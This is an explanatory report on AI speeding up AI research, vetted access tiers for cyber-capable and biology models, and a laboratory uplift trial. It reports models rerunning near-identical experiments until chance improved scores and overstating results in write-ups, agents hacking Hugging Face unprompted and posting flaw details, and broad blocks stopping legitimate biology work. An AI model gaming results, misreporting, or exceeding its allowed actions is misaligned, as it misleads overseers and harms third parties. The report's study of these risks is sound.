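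Progress at Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up AI research substantially. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone.

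These figures are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The assessment compares Anthropic with its own past, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes there. The assessment surprised some well-informed people, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

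Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate in several steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training method uses that power. If the computing power grows no faster than before, researchers must improve the methods about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
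2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become about four to nine times as productive.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the necessary figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Their agreement with Cotra's estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because programmers have badly misjudged their own speed before. Cotra's estimate would also change considerably if the second step gave computing power a different weight.

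The same square root limits what a rival gains from spare engineers. If a laboratory doubles its research labour but has no more computing power for experiments, its pace of discovery rises by 41%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments than before, but OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

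One bottleneck is having a good idea and making it work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for the extra time it needed. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups overstated the results.

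Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still didn't match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also a bottleneck. In the two case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Epoch's test doesn't contradict METR's assessment, because Epoch tested models working alone, while Anthropic's models work with people who choose the questions and discard bad results. A laboratory that may use a model only for billing software can't use it for research in either way. Its researchers gain only the colleagues who move over from the billing team.

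### Numbers for the engineer-month illustration

In the earlier illustration, a firm spends 40 engineer-months a year on weapons and 60 on payroll software, and a model doubles its engineers' speed, saving 50% of their time. The trials found smaller savings. The table uses METR's results of 4% for new programmers and 18% for returning ones, and keeps 50% to allow for the agents of late 2026. No trial has shown a saving that large across a whole job, but METR's estimates are probably too low and agents have improved since the trials.

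The table uses 0.1 and 0.4 for r. The lower value is close to the 11 cents of each extra dollar that governments in the aid data spent on defence. The higher value is the share of freed labour the weapons department would get if the firm divided it in proportion to each department's current number of engineers.

| Time saved | Share that moves (r) | Gain with limits | Gain without limits | Share withheld | Gain with limits, relative to the original 40 |
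|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 87% | 0.6% |
| 4% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 64% | 2.4% |
| 18% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 89% | 2.7% |
| 18% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 14.0 | 69% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 3.0 | 46.0 | 93% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 12.0 | 64.0 | 81% | 30% |

Over this range, permitted use adds between 0.6% and 30% to the weapons department's labour, and the limits withhold between 64% and 93% of what unrestricted access would have added. With an 18% saving and r at 0.1, the firm gains about one engineer-month a year, which is little reason to refuse it a model. At the other end, it gains a full-time weapons engineer, which supports the case for refusal.

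The figures probably overstate the gain. They leave out what the firm pays for the model, and they count time saved on payroll work that, judging by the rewrites, the firm often would not have done otherwise.

### Weapons programmes and rival laboratories

A government at war has more reason than an ordinary firm to pool the hour a week that each employee saves to free up weapons engineers. It can order a ministry to give up staff, and its weapons programme may have work for them. The Danish results are weak evidence about such a case, and r could approach 1. With an 18% saving, the weapons department would then gain 10.8 engineer-months, or 27%, and the limits on use would withhold only about half of the benefit of unrestricted access.

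Other features of weapons work reduce the gain. New staff may need security clearance, and a payroll programmer may take months to become useful on a guidance system. Much of the work needs test ranges or materials that no programmer can supply. A supplier therefore learns more from asking whether a weapons programme lacks programmers than from any average time saving.

A rival AI laboratory can move people more easily, because its product engineers and research engineers often use the same languages and tools, and a manager can reassign them without waiting for a clearance. Suppose the 40 engineer-months in the illustration go to model research and the other 60 to products, with a 50% saving and r at 1. Research labour then rises by 75%. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and the laboratory gets no more computing power, the pace of discovery rises by only 32%.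 With unrestricted access it would have risen by 87%, so the limits prevent about 63% of the gain.

That probably understates how much a laboratory loses under the limits. Cotra points out that making each researcher ten times as fast is worth more than hiring ten times as many, because large teams have to coordinate, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved its speedup by hiring any number of people. A laboratory that moves spare product engineers into research gets a larger team, but its researchers become faster only if they use the model themselves.

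Limits on use are less effective when software written for a permitted purpose can be reused for a restricted one. For example, a program written to schedule jobs on the computers running a chatbot can later schedule training runs.

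## Vetted access to cyber-capable models

In cybersecurity, permitted and forbidden work overlap far more than payroll and weapons do. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can fix it or use it to break into computers that run the program. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore vet people before letting them use their models for the riskier parts of this work. Anthropic also sells some customers the results of a model's work without letting them give the model instructions. These limits block the most direct kinds of misuse, but open-weight models probably match each restricted level of ability after only about half a year.

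### Project Glasswing and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Eleven of them were launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

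On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic kept access narrow because it knew of no developer whose safeguards were robust enough to prevent misuse of a model with such cyber capabilities after a general release.

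Within ten days, however, it had released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Fable 5 blocks some biology work and dual-use cyber work, which helps both attackers and defenders. A block that stops both groups is easier to build than one that can tell them apart, so security teams have to apply for an exemption if their work involves the blocked tasks.

### The June order and the October tiers

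On 12 June the US government issued an order barring foreign nationals from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview). It withdrew the order on 30 June. During those 18 days Anthropic suspended access for all customers, so even Americans could not use the models for harmless work.

Under Anthropic's later rules, access depends on both the user's identity and their purpose. The company's Cyber Verification Program previously offered one level of access to its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October the company replaced this with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

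| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

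An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must also carry out background checks and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic normally keeps records of members' use to look for misuse. It forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier. It reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government.

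Anthropic's reasons for turning applicants down are more relevant to fungibility. It considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on the capabilities or repurpose them. This test covers the applicant's other work as well as its requests to the model, and a supplier has to examine that other work to know where freed resources might go. However, the stated worry is about capabilities, and none of the listed reasons concerns staff time.

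### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI started vetting cyber users two months before Glasswing. It announced the programme on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), together with safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. CyberScoop reported that by May the programme had three levels: a standard model for everyone, the same model for vetted users doing defensive work, and a specialised cyber model for a few users.

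In August OpenAI reorganised vetted access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research. OpenAI tested how often its models answered advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or combine several flaws into one attack (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the Red tier, answered 95.0%.

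Blue access made little difference because it removes only the filters around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was also trained to refuse such requests, and it still refuses them with the filters off. OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that behavior. Blue users benefit more on ordinary defensive work, which the filters sometimes block. This test did not measure that kind of work.

The 2.0% figure is a poor guide to how much attack work the limits prevent. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack. It beat GPT-5.6-Cyber when each model had 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600. A model that refuses nearly all of one set of requests can evidently still do similar work in another setting, so the Red tier expands what the model will agree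 to do more than what it is able to do.

OpenAI has become stricter about access as its models have improved. Under its current rules, users in the Blue tier get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. To get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 models, they need the Red tier, which individuals cannot apply for. Organisations in the Red tier still need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model.

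### Results without the model

In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a more restrictive kind of access that was open to far more customers. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that access is riskiest when a user can steer the model directly. If users receive only a patch or a security alert, a malicious customer has much less to misuse.

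Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, works as follows:

1. The customer selects a collection of its own code.
2. Mythos 5 scans the code. The customer cannot send it instructions.
3. The customer receives a list of flaws, each with a category, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix.
4. The customer can work on the fix with whichever models it already has in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person must approve every patch.

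Other security companies can build similar products, in which Mythos runs in the background on one defined task. They can also offer managed services, where their staff use the model and the customer gets a finished report. That moves the risk to the security company, whose staff have direct access to the model. OpenAI has a comparable scheme that lets approved partners build its cyber models into products and services.

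This arrangement resembles DeepMind's early release of AlphaFold's predictions, except that each customer chooses what the model examines. It prevents most diversion because customers can't ask Mythos for a working attack. The protection is incomplete, since people can sometimes combine individually permitted help into harmful work. Anthropic also says that it and its partners check that the model stays within its task, so they evidently don't rely on the interface alone.

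### What a list of flaws gives away

The transfer of know-how is harder to prevent, because the output is itself useful knowledge. A company that scans its own software will often find flaws in open-source components that thousands of other organisations use. It can report the flaws, or keep them secret and use them to attack those organisations. Anthropic could withhold instructions for exploiting each flaw, but a customer can't repair a flaw without knowing where it is.

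A security fix can be enough for an attacker with a weaker model to build an attack. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, starting from fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Limiting a customer's access to Mythos would not have prevented these attacks, because they required only a public fix and a public model.

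Knowledge of a specific flaw stops being useful against users once they install the update that fixes it, whereas a programmer who learns how to find flaws keeps the skill. A leaked list of flaws is therefore most dangerous in the days or weeks before users update, and on equipment that nobody updates. Faster repairs would make output-only access safer, but Anthropic said in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck.

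### Staff time in security work

An output-only product frees staff time like any other tool, and security staff are unusually easy to reassign because defending a network takes similar skills to attacking one. A transferred employee might be useful within days. Suppose a government agency has 70 people defending its own networks and 30 breaking into foreign ones. A scanner saves the defenders 20% of their time, which frees the equivalent of 14 people, and the agency moves half of them to the attack team. That team grows by seven people, or 23%, without anyone violating the restrictions on the scanner's use.

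The seven people who move to the attack team cannot use the scanner there. If the agency could use the model for all its work, and the model sped up attackers as much as defenders, the attack team would gain the equivalent of about 16 people. The limits therefore prevent 57% of the gain. This share is smaller than in most of the earlier examples because the assumed time saving is small and the defensive team is large.

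At present the agency would probably struggle to free even seven people. A tool that finds thousands of flaws creates work for the people who have to check and repair them. Lambert (2026) discusses this strain in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. So many developers disclosed critical flaws in October that people began to call the month "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders were struggling to keep up. Defenders this busy are unlikely to have spare time for attacks, although an agency could still decide to leave its own networks unrepaired.

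An OpenAI customer describes a larger saving in specialist work. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day for tasks that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of on-and-off attempts. His account is a testimonial in a product announcement, and it compares the model with older models, not with people. If such savings are common, they would free time for people who already know how to build attacks, which would make the choice of customers more important in the Red tier than in the Blue tier.

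### What defenders found and fixed

Before the April announcement, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

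By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity. Anthropic's June announcement did not include the number repaired. The total also doesn't measure how much the programme added, because large technology companies would have found some of these flaws without Mythos.

OpenAI's August announcement lists flaws that the company found with GPT-5.6-Cyber:

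- two in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which an attacker could combine to escape one of its protective barriers
- at least five in a popular mobile operating system
- three critical ones in a popular database
- more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system

OpenAI says that Google has fixed the Chrome problem and that OpenAI is still working with developers on the rest. The number of flaws found, 400 in this case, is a poor measure of safety because until someone repairs them, OpenAI mainly has a list it must keep secret.

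Better evidence of repairs comes from outside the two companies. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a speech prepared for 3 November that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand flaws in its kernel, the core of the system, in the previous month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit flaws. Horne credited AI in general, so these figures can't show how many repairs came from people with vetted access.

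### Access without permission

Attackers can also get hold of models that their developers would not sell to them. The NCSC reported on 24 November that hackers were combining automated attack tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the connection through which a program uses a hosted model, and a reseller who opens an account can sell access to people the developer never checked. This diversion defeats the identity checks unless the developer notices the pattern of use. The quoted phrase doesn't identify the models the resellers offered, so it is not evidence that anyone has bought access to Mythos this way.

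Several of Anthropic's rules make resale harder. Until 15 December 2026, API keys in the lowest tier expire within seven days. After that date, members in that tier can't use API keys at all. The higher tiers require company-controlled devices and limit the number of users. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual members since September and forbids members to pass on their access.

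The models can also break into systems when no customer has asked them to. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), two OpenAI employees said in August that the agents had set up a message board and posted information there about flaws that helped them get in. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Checking customers' identities does not prevent this problem, and giving a model fewer safeguards could make it worse. OpenAI advises members to run cyber models in isolated environments and monitor what they do.

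### How long the restriction matters

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, does not think restrictions can keep a dangerous ability from attackers indefinitely. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she bases her argument on costs. Training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, so a policy can aim to limit who builds one. But once a developer has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. An attacker who wants to shut down a power grid needs a certain level of skill rather than the best model in the world, and that level will soon be cheap.

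Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to prepare. On this view, a short delay is worthwhile if defenders use it, for example, to train the staff of power and water companies, build the best models into security products, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Trying to make the delay permanent would require increasingly intrusive surveillance, because smaller and smaller computers would be able to run a dangerous model.

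The best estimate of the buffer comes from Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on 23 October. Six to seven months before that date is late March to late April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The estimate is therefore too coarse to show whether GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview or only the models just before it.

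The gap may be smaller now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 93 days behind on 3 December. That comparison covers general ability, so either open models are weaker at cybersecurity than at other work or newer ones have caught up since October. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. The UK test mentioned earlier, in which a second developer's model did about as well as Mythos, suggests that six months was the more accurate estimate for closed models too.

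Defenders got more of the buffer if Anthropic gave them access earlier. The first 50 organisations had about six months with Mythos Preview before an open-weight model came close to it, and the next 150 had about four months. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could use the scanner from 21 August, which gave them about two months. Independent researchers could not apply for Mythos until 6 October. By then they had almost no head start on attackers with April-level abilities, although the models on offer were newer and better than April's.

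The most advanced models have also improved. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in simulated computer networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model in August, never broke into that network. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the capabilities that those limits withhold from ordinary customers. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, they will reach this level in the first half of 2027.

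Attackers are meanwhile succeeding with much less. The NCSC's November report describes a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. The tools often began as software for red teams, and they let a model search for weaknesses and try them one after another. They are faster, cheaper and more persistent than a person. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

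None of the weaknesses were new, according to the NCSC, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Restricting Mythos could not have stopped them, because the attackers did not need a model that finds unknown flaws. The restriction matters more for well-defended targets, which have already fixed the known weaknesses. Exploitation of newly found flaws did not show a matching rise, which is consistent with the restriction working there, but also with attackers simply having easier targets.

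The attack tools also illustrate a risk that Toner acknowledged, that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models if that happens, so the buffer could end well before an open model matches the restricted one on a benchmark. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable. Defenders who get a better model through vetted access still have to install the patches.

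### Who chooses the defenders

These programmes give two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, a great deal of influence over who can defend themselves. Axios has called them "cybersecurity's kingmakers". Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, were among Glasswing's launch partners, so they could work with Mythos before many of their competitors. A small firm without a public record has more trouble proving that it is legitimate. Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days, but its rules don't describe an appeal to anyone outside the company. Through its role in Specialized Access, the US government also has a say in which foreign power grids can have the most thorough tests.

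Both companies answer that they want to spread access widely. OpenAI says defenders everywhere need advanced defensive abilities, which should not belong to only a few organisations. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. In August it offered another $35 million in credits to people who secure open-source software. It has also suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing.

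The record partly supports them, since Anthropic went from giving access to about 50 organisations to accepting applications from individuals within six months. The output-only products help most with this problem, because a customer can have Mythos scan its code without persuading Anthropic to give it direct access. But both companies also earn money from the products, and neither has offered to let an outside body decide who gets access.

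Open-weight models weaken both developers' power to choose who gets access and the protection that vetting provides against attackers, because nobody has to apply to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic will still choose who gets each of their new models first, and the separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber suggests that OpenAI is becoming more selective about who gets its strongest models.

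## Restricted biology models and laboratory trials

Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, such as growing cells and handling samples, so advice from a model is only one of several things a person would need. A hacker, by contrast, can carry out an attack from the same computer used to ask a model for help. Anthropic and OpenAI block the riskiest biological help in their general models and offer more of it to approved scientists. In the largest public laboratory trial, novices using AI models from mid-2025 were no more likely to complete the central tasks than novices with only the internet. That result is weak evidence about trained teams or current models.

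### Blocks in the general models

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers enforce the block by looking for risky requests and answers. When a classifier detects one, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology, instead of refusing it.

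In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, and in its tests this cut biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology. Anthropic kept the block this broad because biology has the same dual-use problem as cybersecurity. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

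Anthropic treats even the weaker model, Opus 5, as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the higher CB-2 level if it can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon of this kind. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

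The blocks take away very little general scientific help. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores reflects how much help the blocks remove. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research. A virologist could therefore use Fable 5.2, the public model, for most ordinary research computing. Few of the tasks can have involved the blocked fields, so the scores don't measure how well the blocks would stop a virologist from getting help in those fields.

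### Access for approved biologists

In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but limited biologists and chemists to Opus models. At the time, the company was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. By default, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days.

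Members get both a stronger model and fewer blocked requests. In a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, which was higher than Mythos 5.1's score. If the safeguards on Opus interfere with a protein designer's work, removing them probably matters more than switching to Mythos.

OpenAI built a separate family of models for this work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first in April for business customers in the United States. Eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply since September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users.

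OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for the most advanced biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, and a member needs a further review to move up to Research. Both tiers cover internal work only, so a company can't build the model into a product for outsiders.

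Much of what a biologist needs is available without approval. OpenAI gives everyone a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. At its launch, the restricted model GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on only 6 of the 11 tasks in a benchmark of laboratory research, so users without approval could do at least as well on the other five with GPT-5.4. Vetted institutions can also apply for a less restricted version of OpenAI's general services. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

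### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested how much AI models help novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, so the trial measured what novices gain from access without those limits.

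Participants spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, an equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them unnecessary, but no instructions. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but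 not against a moderate one.

The other results mostly favour AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps in the work. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the trial's best estimate of the effect, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because they turned to it after the main comparison proved too weak.

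### What held the novices back

One explanation is that novices lacked manual skill, which a chatbot can't give them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like. If lack of manual skill is what limits novices, help with reading and planning adds little.

But the novices did best at growing cells, which researchers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Far fewer completed the DNA assembly and virus tasks. To assemble the DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces and materials, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to ask for the correct ones. Some of the failures therefore came from bad advice that the novices couldn't recognise as bad, and a better model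 could fix that.

The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Anyone working in secret would face all of these difficulties, and a model's advice would help with only some of them.

The same advice can matter much more to a trained team than to a novice. Suppose a project succeeds only if both the plan and the laboratory work are right. A novice has a 50% chance of getting the plan right and a 10% chance of getting the laboratory work right, so the project has a 5% chance of success. If a model raises the chance of a good plan to 75%, the overall chance rises to 7.5%. For a trained team that starts with the same chance of a good plan but has an 80% chance of getting the laboratory work right, the overall chance rises from 40% to 60%. Success becomes 1.5 times as likely for both, but the novice gains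 2.5 percentage points and the team gains 20.

A trained team may also already plan well. If it has a 90% chance of getting the plan right, even a perfect plan would raise its overall chance of success by only 8 points. The model's value to the team then depends on whether it can speed up the laboratory work or supply expertise the team lacks, and a trial of novices can't measure either.

### Newer models

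The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old, and even GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. One weakness that held participants back was that the models of 2025 often misled novices on work such as designing DNA assembly. Developers have since worked on this, and GPT-Rosalind's most notable improvement over GPT-5.4 was on a test of that skill. Participants with a current model might get past that task more often, though they would still have to do the laboratory work.

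Trials outside the laboratory also show improvement. In April, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview included a trial on virology protocols. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. But a better protocol may not lead to better laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has the same limitation, because its 57 novices answered questions and wrote code but did no laboratory work.

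Benchmark scores are an even weaker guide. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.22. But models were already outscoring experts on such tests when Active Site ran its trial, and the models gave the novices only modest help.

Safeguards have also changed. Active Site's participants used models without classifiers, whereas virology questions to Fable 5.2 are now blocked. The trial may therefore understate what current models can do and overstate what the public can get from them.

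### Trained teams

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes tests in which most participants used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards removed. Specialists worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. None gave it a 4, the score for insights that only a world-leading expert could provide.

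These ratings are opinions, and no comparison group worked without the model. The biologists who had tried both models rated the later release, Mythos 5.1, no higher than Mythos 5.

Another exercise tested whether the model could replace specialist knowledge. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and help from AI experts, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team attempted it without the model, and the teams only had to produce a plan. Even so, the result suggests that a lack of specialist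 knowledge is becoming less of a constraint for people with broad training.

Expertise also helps people use the model. Mythos 5.1 tended to give optimistic plans with guessed figures, then revise them readily when someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others left them in their plans. The model can therefore help an expert more than a novice, even though the novice has more to learn.

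Mythos 5.1 may also be more capable than its scores suggest. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, estimates that human participants in a test of RNA sequence design had 2 to 10 times the resources given to the model. It also criticises Anthropic for adding no new automated tests for the CB-2 level since at least late May.

An organisation can move experts to forbidden work, as the firm in the earlier illustration moved payroll programmers. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state institute could use a general model to analyse data for a vaccine, then assign a biologist no longer needed for that analysis to secret weapons work. The biologist would bring laboratory skills that Active Site's novices lacked.

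Trained researchers can also break the rules. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic blocked a group that had hidden its location and the purpose of its work, but did not establish whether the group wanted to make a weapon.

### Restricted data, equipment and computing power

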